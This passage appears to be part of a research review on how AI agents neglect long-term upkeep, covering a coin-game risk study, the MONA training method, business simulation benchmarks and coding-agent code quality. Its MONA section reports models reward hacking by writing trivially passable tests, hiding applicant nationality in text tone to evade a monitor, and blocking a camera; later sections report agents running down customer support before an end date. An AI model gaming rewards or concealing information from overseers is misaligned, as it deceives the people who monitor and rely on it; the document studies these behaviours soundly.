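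The user can also state a horizon in the prompt. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tried this with a coin game in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money, and the player never loses more than they have.

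In a three-round game, starting with gold gives an average final balance of $6.88 with the best play afterward, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. In a ten-round game, starting with silver is better, at $11 compared with $10 for gold. Three models that reason at length before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. Two models without this kind of reasoning chose silver in both games. When prompted to answer quickly, the three reasoning models also chose silver in the short game.

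The reasoning models seemed to take their horizon from the prompt, but these were early-2025 models, and the researchers present the test as an illustration without statistical significance. Gemini's reasoning about debts also changed between the two games. In its ten-round calculation, it counted the full $10 as a loss if it lost the last flip, however little money it had left, which it hadn't done in the three-round game. Its choice of silver was right, but this change might have produced that choice at any horizon.

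### When the owner looks further ahead

The coin game illustrates a more general analysis by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, who study an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the run ends. The agent loses what it had left, and the owner may have to bear the rest of the loss.

The analysis is about risk, but skipping upkeep is often the same kind of gamble. A server that misses a security patch will probably be fine until Friday, and if the job ends then, the agent may never see what happens afterwards.

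In the researchers' main example, an AI assistant chooses how to answer a user whose patience acts as the budget. This is the choice with a budget of 10 and one round left:

| Answer | Possible results | Average for the owner | Average for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

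The owner would choose the moderate answer, but the agent chooses the very detailed one because it can lose at most 10, even if the owner loses 100.

An agent that runs out of budget misses all later rewards, so it loses more when more rounds remain. An agent with little budget and a long horizon therefore tends to choose whatever keeps it going. This can be too cautious for the owner, since the safest answer earns a reward of only 1 per round. With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest average reward, and the budget it needs for this gets smaller as the end approaches.

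How much longer the horizon must be depends on how much safer the safer choice is. An extra round is worth something only if the agent is still running, so each one adds a little more to the value of the choice with better odds of survival. The researchers estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to

value of the agent's position ÷ difference in the chance of surviving the next step

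Halving the difference in survival roughly doubles the extra rounds needed. In the plotted example, the agent stops choosing the risky action between 100 and 200 rounds, so an owner who extended the horizon from 10 rounds to 20 might see no change.

Larger penalties don't help either. If the owner raises the penalty for the worst result from 100 to 1,000, an agent with a budget of 10 still loses only 10. The owner has to make some other action more attractive, one that can't produce the worst result. This isn't always possible. The same problem arises when a long-lived asset fails after the agent's horizon, because a penalty the agent never receives has no effect, whatever its size.

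### Short horizons as a safety measure

A longer horizon can also give an agent more ways to *reward hack*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. The agent can use an early step to weaken the check on a later one, and neither step has to look suspicious on its own. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people may fail to spot such plans as AI systems become more capable, so training should avoid rewarding such plans.

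Their method is called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. After each action, the environment may give an immediate reward. An overseer then judges how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. The overseer can be a person, an AI system or a fixed formula. Training then makes the action more or less likely according to the sum of these two numbers:

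- ordinary training: immediate reward + expected later rewards
- MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's approval

This is the same as setting γ to zero and having the overseer look ahead. The MONA paper proves that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, although it may still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. The paper also describes a version that counts rewards over a few future steps, which gives the agent a rolling horizon.

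The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first two, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model took two steps per episode and received the same rewards under both methods. The methods differed only in whether the second step's reward was also used to train the first step.

In the programming task, the model first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code could pass. This model earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

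The tests here are a small asset that the model makes in one step and relies on in the next. The longer horizon made the tests worse, because weak tests made the later reward easier to earn. Lengthening an agent's horizon therefore improves upkeep only if later rewards depend on the asset being in good condition.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one. Changing only the nationality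 greatly reduced its score, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Short-sighted agents did the intended job, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. In a version that trained a neural network, data released with the paper show that the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA it never did, and it did the intended job 99.9% of the time.

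MONA limits performance because an agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its merit. The researchers give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players at first but later proved brilliant. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. In early 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They also acknowledged an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a model trained this way might still learn to pursue longer plans.

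### Whether the overseer can look after upkeep

In principle, an overseer who cares about upkeep can get a short-sighted agent to do it by rewarding the work right away. Suppose clearing a stretch of ditch costs the farmer £1,000, and the landlord, who inspects the field every year, credits her with £3,000 as soon as she has done it. She would clear it even if she never thought beyond the current year, and even in the last year of her lease. As with a payment at handover, the landlord has to know what a cleared stretch is worth.

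The overseer also has to judge the work without seeing its results. For the billing program, some of the best evidence of good upkeep is how easily programmers can change the code six months later. Using the outcome of the agent's work as approval would bring back the long-horizon incentives that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues tried a mild version of this in the loan task. An unchanging copy of the model made the decision from each rewritten application, and its score became the approval. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary.

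Overseers can make predictions instead, presumably from experience with other projects. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer should usually estimate how useful an action will be if the agent carries on from there. For harder cases, they also consider prediction markets and research teams. Approval doesn't have to be perfect. In Camera Dropbox, adding random errors to the approval meant the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking.

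A learned overseer may be harder to use. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval scores with a classifier that predicted whether an action was part of intended behaviour or cheating. The best version produced no reward hacking, but the agent did the intended job only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, so the low success rate may mostly reflect too little training. The absence of cheating isn't very informative either, because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera first.

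None of these environments includes an asset that someone takes over after the episode ends. An overseer who thinks only about finishing the current task would approve the same tangled fix that passes the tests, so the overseer's instructions would have to mention later users. Even then, the agent might learn to add neat comments that please the overseer while the code's structure gets worse.

Some upkeep also looks harmful at first. Reorganising the billing program might break it for twenty edits before it works again. A short-sighted agent will make the first of those edits only if the overseer understands what the other nineteen will achieve.

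## AI agents running simulated businesses

Researchers have built simulated businesses in which an AI agent sets prices, buys stock and looks after customers for months of simulated time. Stock, goodwill and product quality build up or run down as the agent works, so these simulations can show how agents treat long-lived assets. The simulations use very different scoring rules, though, and an agent that neglects its customers may be doing what the rule rewards.

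### What counts on the last day

Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson published in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a vending machine. It scores the agent on net worth, so unsold stock counts on the last day. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for 365 days and counts only money. If the agent buys a crate of drinks on day 364 and doesn't sell it by the end, its score falls by the full price of the crate.

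CEO-Bench also counts only money, and its score leaves out more of the simulated company's assets. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional subscription software company, for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, so the agent has to keep paying for development to hold its position. It also pays for operations, which reduce outages and clear support requests. Customers pay every 30 days, so from about day 470 each has only one payment left. After that, the customer brings in at most a little advertising revenue but still uses computing power that the company pays for. On day 500, a company with 10,000 happy customers scores no more than one with the same cash and no customers.

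The credit for leftover stock in *CEO Arena* seems to have mattered little. When the researchers recalculated all 216 company results without it, the agents' ranking stayed the same. But the agents had played with the credit in force, so the recalculation doesn't show how they would have managed their stock without it.

SMB Bench, the wholesaler simulation by Bansal and colleagues, gives the agent more credit for the condition in which it leaves the business. The score is the change in the value of the business over a 90-day quarter, after deducting a reserve for lost demand that counts 28 days of missing orders at 30% of their price. If short deliveries have cut a restaurant's orders from $200 a day to $80 (invented figures), the deduction is 28 × 0.3 × $120, or $1,008. The restaurant might have kept ordering $200 a day for years, so the deduction probably covers only part of the loss. The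 agent therefore has some reason to keep the customer, even late in the quarter, but perhaps less than the owner has.

### Buying produce for ninety days

Each simulated morning in SMB Bench starts a new conversation, so the agent's only information about earlier days is in its notebook and the company's records. It can make up to 60 tool calls to check sales, compare suppliers and place orders. It can also turn on *shortfall cover* for any of the six restaurant and catering customers. If the warehouse runs short of something a covered customer ordered, the simulator buys it at a local market for about two and a half times the wholesale price. Cover is a kind of upkeep because it costs money now and protects later orders.

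There are six businesses, and each runs under three conditions:

- In normal quarters, customers put up with short deliveries.
- In customer-loss quarters, they order less afterwards.
- In supplier-shock quarters, they also order less afterwards, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier delivers late and cancels more often.

On the first morning, the agent sees exactly the same information in all three.

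For comparison, the researchers wrote three programs that don't use a language model. The first is a fixed buying rule that uses the last 14 days of sales to order enough stock to cover demand until the next delivery, plus a buffer of a day and a half. It made an average of $6,412 a quarter. The second, a scripted expert that protects every customer from the first day and combines orders to save on delivery fees, made $10,795. The third, a solver with knowledge of the future, made $16,923.

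Sixteen language models attempted 864 quarters, of which 859 produced a valid score. Only three models beat the fixed buying rule on average, and none beat it reliably in every run. These are the average results for some of them, with the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters combined as "changed" quarters:

| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
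| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Several models did almost as well as the rule, or better, until their mistakes had delayed effects. Opus 5.5 trailed the rule by only $650 in normal quarters but by almost $8,000 in changed ones. The leaders' advantage is uncertain. Fable 5.2 led the rule by 1% of revenue in changed quarters, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.56% to 2.56%) includes zero.

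The researchers screened 42 candidate tasks and kept a delayed effect only if ignoring it cost at least 0.25% of revenue in four or more of the six businesses and the agent could do something about it. The results therefore show how agents cope when upkeep is profitable, but give little evidence of how often it is profitable in ordinary businesses. All three researchers work at Oro AI, which built and publishes the benchmark and has an interest in the environment looking useful for training.

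### Writing down the problem without fixing it

Bansal and colleagues looked more closely at nine of the models and found that all nine bought less produce than the fixed rule, by between 5% and 42%. Runs that bought less tended to earn less. In 107 of the 136 cases where an agent had written down its own forecast of demand for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, planned a "modest increase", and was out of it on nine of the next ten days.

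The researchers also checked whether the missing orders would have been worth placing. They took 50 cases in which Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after a bad week, that a product needed more stock. The agents had raised their orders in only eight of these cases. When the researchers replayed the quarters with the noted orders added, the final result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. The extra stock would have raised the agents' own scores by the end of the quarter, so failing to buy it was a planning failure.

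The agents treated customers similarly. In 323 quarters, short deliveries reduced later orders. The agent linked the falling orders to its own shortfalls in 69 of those quarters. In 12 of the 69, it also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings of writing this down. Grok 4.7 made the link in 26 quarters but never extended cover to all six customers that quickly. In one quarter, Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on cover until day 71.

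The figure of 12 quarters out of 323 understates how well the agents did. Gemini 4 Argon had full cover by day 14 in every customer-loss quarter, so it had little to diagnose and nothing to fix. Comparing 12 with 69 is more informative, although even some of those 69 agents may already have been protecting a few customers.

Some agents failed at an earlier stage, because they never found out that shortages drove customers away. In both the normal and customer-loss versions of one business, Grok 4.7 saw no evidence that short deliveries reduced later orders, so it decided to leave cover off until it did. This was harmless in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version orders from customers without cover fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual volume. On day 89 of that run, its notes still listed the question as unverified. A run by Gemini 4 Argon shows that a small test was enough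 to find out. It covered two customers on day 2 and left four without cover. By day 10 those four customers' orders had roughly halved while the other two ordered as much as before, so it covered all six that morning.

Argon also had trouble saving notes, because the notebook rejects any single entry over 4,000 bytes and Argon often tried to rewrite the whole notebook at once. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went 40 days or more without saving a note. Someone who saw only its purchases might mistake the effects for indifference to the future.

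The approaching end of the quarter probably did not cause the neglect, because most agents had at least as much cover near the end as near the start. In customer-loss quarters, eight of the fifteen models with published figures had more cover on day 88 than on day 14, two had full cover on both days, and five had less, by at most 2.8 percentage points. Several of those five had almost no cover to withdraw. The closing reserve gave agents a reason to protect customers to the end, so this result may not apply to a benchmark that counts only cash.

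The agents' explanations reveal little about their motives. Many companies publish only a summary of a model's reasoning. In 91 decisions, Astra's or Sol's notebook recorded why the agent had held back an order, but the summary never included the reason.

### Training from the middle of a quarter

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train a better buyer. In one early attempt, they rewarded decisions about a single product, onions, one morning at a time. The reward went up, but profit over the full 90 days went down. Big orders overfilled the storerooms, and the one-morning reward didn't account for how stock would age or how much cash other products would need. The short training horizon directly hurt profit, although the reward was also too narrow because it covered only onions.

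Copying successful agents didn't work either. The researchers trained a model on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs. When the model took over a business on day 60, it broke down before the end of the quarter in 17 of 24 tests, mostly because it wrote malformed commands, and it never beat the original agent.

Their main method starts partway through a finished quarter:

1. Take a run by a leading model and pick a morning between day 60 and day 85.
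2. Replay the run up to that morning, so that stock, cash and customers are exactly as they were.
3. Let the model in training play the rest of the quarter four times from there.
4. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if it ends with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise.

The training procedure then strengthens or weakens the actions in each attempt according to

(own reward − average reward of the four) ÷ average reward of the four

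If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets a weight of 3 and the other three get −1 each. If all four succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them. The reward covers everything up to the close, including the write-off of unsaleable stock and the reserve for lost orders.

The researchers also tried using profit in dollars as the reward, but the value assigned to an early ending distorted the learning, much as it had with Kobayashi's pendulum. An attempt that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000, which pulled the group's average so low that three poor attempts looked excellent by comparison. With the dollar reward, the share of attempts that reached the end fell from 100% to 69% on the same starting mornings, compared with 94% when the reward was 0 or 1.

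They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with the main method for only four rounds of updates. They then ran the trained and untrained models for twelve quarters each on a business kept out of training, using the same instructions. The untrained model lost an average of $5,984 a quarter and the trained one lost $4,495. The improvement of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. On another business, which they had used to develop the instructions, the trained model scored higher only because one untrained run failed and received a score of −$25,000. Among completed quarters, the trained model was $859 behind, with a standard error of $1,756.

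Its behaviour changed more clearly. The untrained model turned cover off partway through a quarter 5.8 times on average, and the trained model did so once. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one. The model noticed that empty shelves were hiding lost sales about as often after training (85.6% of the time) as before (84.7%). Training seems to have improved its follow-through more than its understanding, though the evidence comes from only one test business.

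Steady protection was expensive, however, and some of this upkeep cost more than it was worth. The trained agent spent $11,868 a quarter at the local market, compared with $4,190 for Astra. About 90% of the trained agent's spending there went on emergency purchases made while affordable wholesale offers were available, and a larger stock would have cost less. The agent also maintained this protection in normal quarters, when customers would have tolerated a short delivery. It lost $3,557 on average in those quarters, while Astra made $5,218.

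The trained agent also prepared for the close. One of its plans for day 89 reads "NO BUY (d90+ arrivals worthless at close)". Training had rewarded this kind of timing. For example, one attempt earned more from operations than the run it had to beat but still finished behind, because it bought 3,458 kg in the last five days and the scoring wrote off $808 of stock.

A wholesaler open for business on day 90 would want deliveries that morning. The reserve accounts for customers lost to earlier shortages, but the score does not account for an empty delivery schedule. The amounts are small, and no real shop opens the next day. Still, this is a fairly clear example of the reasoning behind horizon neglect, because the agent gave the end date as its reason for not buying.

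### Five hundred days in charge of a software company

CEO-Bench gives agents more time and more ways to fail. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs went bankrupt. Only three models finished any run with more than the initial $1 million. Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8's with $2.4 million. Sol's other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190.

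A simple rule without a language model made $15.8 million. It keeps its prices fixed, concentrates on one group of customers and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for them. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because the researchers tried 24 versions on the same random seed that the agents faced and reported the best. The rule could also look up the best advertising channel, while the agents had to discover it.

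A well-timed wind-down would also add little to the rule's final cash. As described, the rule doesn't cut development or advertising near the end. Over the last 30 days these cost about $208,500, or 1.3% of its final cash, so stopping them could have added no more than that. Final cash is therefore a poor way to detect horizon neglect, because even the effect of abandoning every long-lived asset in the last month would be hidden by differences of millions of dollars between runs.

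Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early on and then let it fall to zero around the middle of its best run. Sol's customers dwindled to zero by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week.

The first two would have dismayed an owner who wanted a working company on day 501. But with 80 days left, a new customer could still have made two or three payments, so the end date alone doesn't explain why Sol had none. Competitors may have raised customers' expectations so far that winning customers back would have cost more than they would pay. If so, closing down was right under a cash-only score; if not, it was a planning failure. Chen and colleagues didn't test what would have happened if the agents had kept investing.

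The best evidence of an agent planning around the end is a program that Fable 5 wrote on day 469 to forecast its cash. The weekly operations budget in this plan falls steeply over the last five weeks:

| Week | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations budget | $35,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 | $14,000 | $7,000 |

The budget falls by 80%, while the plan's central forecast implies that the number of customers falls by less than a fifth, so the loss of customers can't explain most of the cut. The farmer's calculation predicts that upkeep will decline as the end approaches, because fewer payments remain for better support to protect.

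Only 325 customers were due to pay in week 70, so the plan switches the product to a cheaper AI model that week and then switches back. It assumes that just 8% of the 325 would stay. By the plan's figures, this saves about $130,000 in computing costs and gives up about $40,000 in payments. The customers who left would next have paid after day 500, so losing them costs nothing more.

This looks like a clear case of horizon neglect, but an owner with no end date might also have let these customers go. Each paid about $160 a month and used about $150 of computing power on the better model, so the company may have made no profit on them after support costs. That owner would have had more reason to worry about the company's reputation, though, which cancellations damage in this simulation.

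This was also a plan, and the published results don't break down development or operations spending by date. Chen and colleagues released the agents' full action records, so other researchers could compare each agent's spending in the last two months with its earlier spending. In the central forecast, the whole plan added only about $16,000 to Fable 5's score of $12.6 million.

In the 50-day version, every model tested finished with less than $1 million. This doesn't show that the models neglected the long term, because either too much investment or too little could produce that result. Fable 5's best 500-day run had also fallen to about $626,000 by day 30, because it was paying for growth that would bring in money later. An agent that did almost nothing would probably finish slightly below $1 million too, because the company pays for computing capacity every day.

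CEO-Bench also leaves out security and compliance, which are among the kinds of upkeep that a software company could most easily put off.

### Investing too late

The bargaining game *SidConArena* rewards early investment, but the language models tended to invest too late. Players bid for technologies and colonies that turn some resources into more valuable ones each turn. In the researchers' example, an agent saved its resources and kept a balanced stock, and each of its turns looked sensible on its own. But it bought few technologies or colonies early, so it had little to convert into points in the late rounds.

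This investment would have paid off before the end of the game, so the agent's horizon was no reason for it to hold back. The researchers call short-sighted planning a major failure but give no figure for how often it happened. Many of the models they tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, are now fairly old.

Agents in the game also often overpaid for ships, which serve as money in the auctions, even though their instructions listed a ship's value as about one unit. One agent gave three units of industry, worth 3, for a single ship. An agent that misjudges current prices like this is unlikely to accurately estimate what a machine will produce over several turns.

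### Which cause fits

Most of the neglect in these simulations looks like planning failure. The wholesale buyers skipped purchases that would have raised their own scores, and more than half of the CEO-Bench runs ended in bankruptcy, which doesn't benefit an agent whether its horizon is short or long. Changing the software that agents worked through also made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 through Claude Code and Sol through Codex, both tools designed for programming, the agents took fewer actions and did worse, although the end date and scoring method were the same.

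The owner's lack of information plays little part, since the simulator tracks the state of every customer. CEO-Bench leaves customers out of the final score because its designers chose to count cash. But empty shelves and silent customers did hide the damage from the agents. Better records or small tests like Argon's might help with that.

The few signs of horizon neglect come mostly from the last days or weeks of a run. The trained buyer stopped ordering because later deliveries would be worthless to it, and Fable 5 planned to run down its operations. The online shop agent that mistook day 285 for the end is another example. All three agents took the end date into account, but only Fable 5's plan clearly involved running down something that customers relied on.

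These examples may be rare partly because most agents plan too poorly to time their neglect. The model with the best result in CEO-Bench also made the most detailed plan for the final weeks. If other agents get better at this kind of planning, they will probably lose fewer customers in the middle of a run and may abandon more of them at the end, unless doing so lowers their score.

A direct test would change only the end date, and SMB Bench already has most of what the test needs. Researchers could restore the same business at day 60, tell one group of agents that it closes on day 90 and another on day 180, and compare the two groups' cover and stock on day 80. Repeating the test without the reserve for lost orders would show how much the agents' care for customers depends on that reserve.

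## The condition in which coding agents leave software

The simulated shops disappear when a run ends, but code usually stays in use. A company may run a billing program for twenty years, and most of what it spends on the program will go on changing it after the first version is finished. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, cite a classic estimate that maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost. (They are a different team from the one behind CEO-Bench.)

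### Technical debt

Code deteriorates because people keep changing it, and hurried changes make later ones harder. Suppose a billing program calculates sales tax in one place, and a programmer now needs the same calculation for refunds. Copying the lines is quicker than reorganising the program so that both parts share them, and the tests pass either way. A year later the tax rate changes, someone corrects the first copy and misses the second, and the program still calculates refunds at the old rate.

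Upkeep here means merging the two copies, splitting up functions that have grown too long to follow, and writing tests that will catch future mistakes. (A function is a named block of code that does a particular job.) Customers don't notice this work. Programmers call the first two tasks *refactoring*, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

*Technical debt* is the usual name for what builds up when programmers skip upkeep. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition, which is design or coding choices that are convenient in the short term but make later changes more costly or impossible. The time saved is the loan, and the extra work on each later change is the interest. If copying the tax lines saves two hours and adds half an hour to every later change (invented figures), the saving is gone after four changes. A programmer who makes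 only three more changes before moving to another job still saves half an hour by copying. An agent whose episode ends when the tests pass makes no later changes, so it never does any of the extra work.

### Agents that extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks can't detect technical debt because nobody changes the code after the agent submits it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier work. It has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint. At each later one, it receives new requirements and the files it left behind, but no record of its earlier conversation.

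One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the tool will have a lot to rewrite. The requirements describe only what the program should do, and the tests stay hidden, so the agent has to choose the internal design itself.

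Orlanski and colleagues measure the condition of the code in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. *Structural erosion* is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions in it. Each function has a mass:

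mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one large function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, so its mass is 200. The program also has ten small functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4 and a mass of 20. Erosion is 200/400, or 0.50. If the agent adds a new feature to the large function, bringing it to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, its mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 0.64. If the agent instead writes the feature as two new functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 5, erosion falls to 0.44.

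None of the 15 models tested solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is harsh because each checkpoint repeats the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make all later checkpoints fail. GPT 5.5 passed 66.8% of checkpoints when only the tests of core features are counted.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint the function had 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had dropped the library and written a separate pair of branches for each of seven options, all on the same template.

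### The comparison with human code

Programs that people write also get messier over time. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 saved changes, or commits, from each project's history:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
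| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in average quality is large, but the growth rates are harder to compare. Each agent step adds a set of features, while two sampled commits might be separated by a small fix or by years. The patterns used to measure verbosity also come partly from wasteful code that agents had written, which probably makes the agents look somewhat worse. Duplication can also reflect a project's chosen layout. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps separate files for each family of models.

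It is less clear how much the erosion matters. It had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). Program length predicted cost much better (0.502). The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but a longer program takes more reading however tidy it is. Problems had at most eight checkpoints, which may be too few for most of the harm from erosion to appear. An owner who needed only those versions might not have wanted much refactoring.

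### Asking for cleaner code

The basic prompt in *SlopCodeBench* told agents to meet the requirements in full and added that this was all they needed to do. Orlanski and colleagues also tried an "anti-slop" prompt, which asked for clean code and warned against oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks:

| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
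| GPT 5.3 Codex, basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4, basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.4, anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5, basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT 5.5, anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, code from GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had less erosion than the average human project. But the prompt lists several faults that the two measures detect, so the scores may overstate how much easier the code became to work with. A third prompt, which told the agent to plan first and refactor at the end, had a smaller effect on quality. The two added prompts raised costs by about 12% on average.

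The code started out better but usually kept getting worse at about the same rate. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. Quality declined by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average, so GPT 5.5's initial 28-point improvement in erosion equals roughly twenty checkpoints of decline. That might be enough for an owner who plans a few more versions, but one who expects to keep the program for twenty years would still need someone to clean it up.

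### Updating real projects

*SWE-CI* starts from code that people wrote. In each of its 100 tasks, AI agents must change an older version of an open-source Python project until it passes a newer version's tests. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. The same model normally plays both roles.

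Chen, Xu and colleagues tested 20 models. Most got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without at some point breaking a feature that had worked. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks. But the instructions barred the programmer agent from running tests, which human programmers normally do before submitting a change, and this restriction probably caused some of the breakage.

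Progress in each round is measured by the number of tests that pass. If n is that number now, n₀ the number at the start and n* the number for the newer version, the score for the round is

- (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀), if n is at least n₀
- (n − n₀) / n₀, if n is below n₀

A score of 1 means the agents have closed the whole gap, and −1 means they have broken every test that used to pass. *EvoScore* is a weighted average of the scores a₁ to a_N over N rounds:

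EvoScore = (w·a₁ + w²·a₂ + … + wᴺ·a_N) / (w + w² + … + wᴺ)

The researchers write the weight w as γ, but unlike a discount factor, it makes later rounds count more when it is above 1.

Suppose the old version passes 80 tests and the new one passes 100. One agent makes quick fixes that later get in its way, while another spends the first round reorganising the code:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, w = 1 | EvoScore, w = 2 |
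|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick agent, tests passed | 94 | 92 | 90 | | |
| Quick agent, score | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Careful agent, tests passed | 84 | 92 | 98 | | |
| Careful agent, score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The quick agent wins when every round counts equally. At w = 2, the rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8, and the careful agent wins. The two agents tie when w is about 1.12.

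When Chen, Xu and colleagues raised the weight on later rounds, the MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models fell in the rankings, and the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. The researchers take this as a sign that some companies put more emphasis on maintainable code. It could also mean that some models start slowly for other reasons, since a slow start followed by a good finish earns the same EvoScore whatever caused it. EvoScore also assigns no value to the state of the code after the last round, so a shortcut in that round doesn't lower the agent's score, however much weight later rounds get.

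The researchers also compared the agents' finished code with the human version. Fifteen of the 20 models did better on a checker for surface conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on an index of maintainability. The agents also changed fewer lines than the human programmers had. Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that the agents made the smallest changes that would work and didn't put effort into structure. However, the agents had been told to make only the necessary changes and warned against expanding the scope.

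### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor

The evidence from everyday use comes mostly from slightly older tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. Most of the projects adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, judging by when a Cursor settings file first appeared.

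They matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't adopted Cursor and compared how the two groups changed. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, attributes any extra change among the adopters to Cursor. It assumes that the two groups would have changed similarly without Cursor, which seems reasonable because they had done so before adoption.

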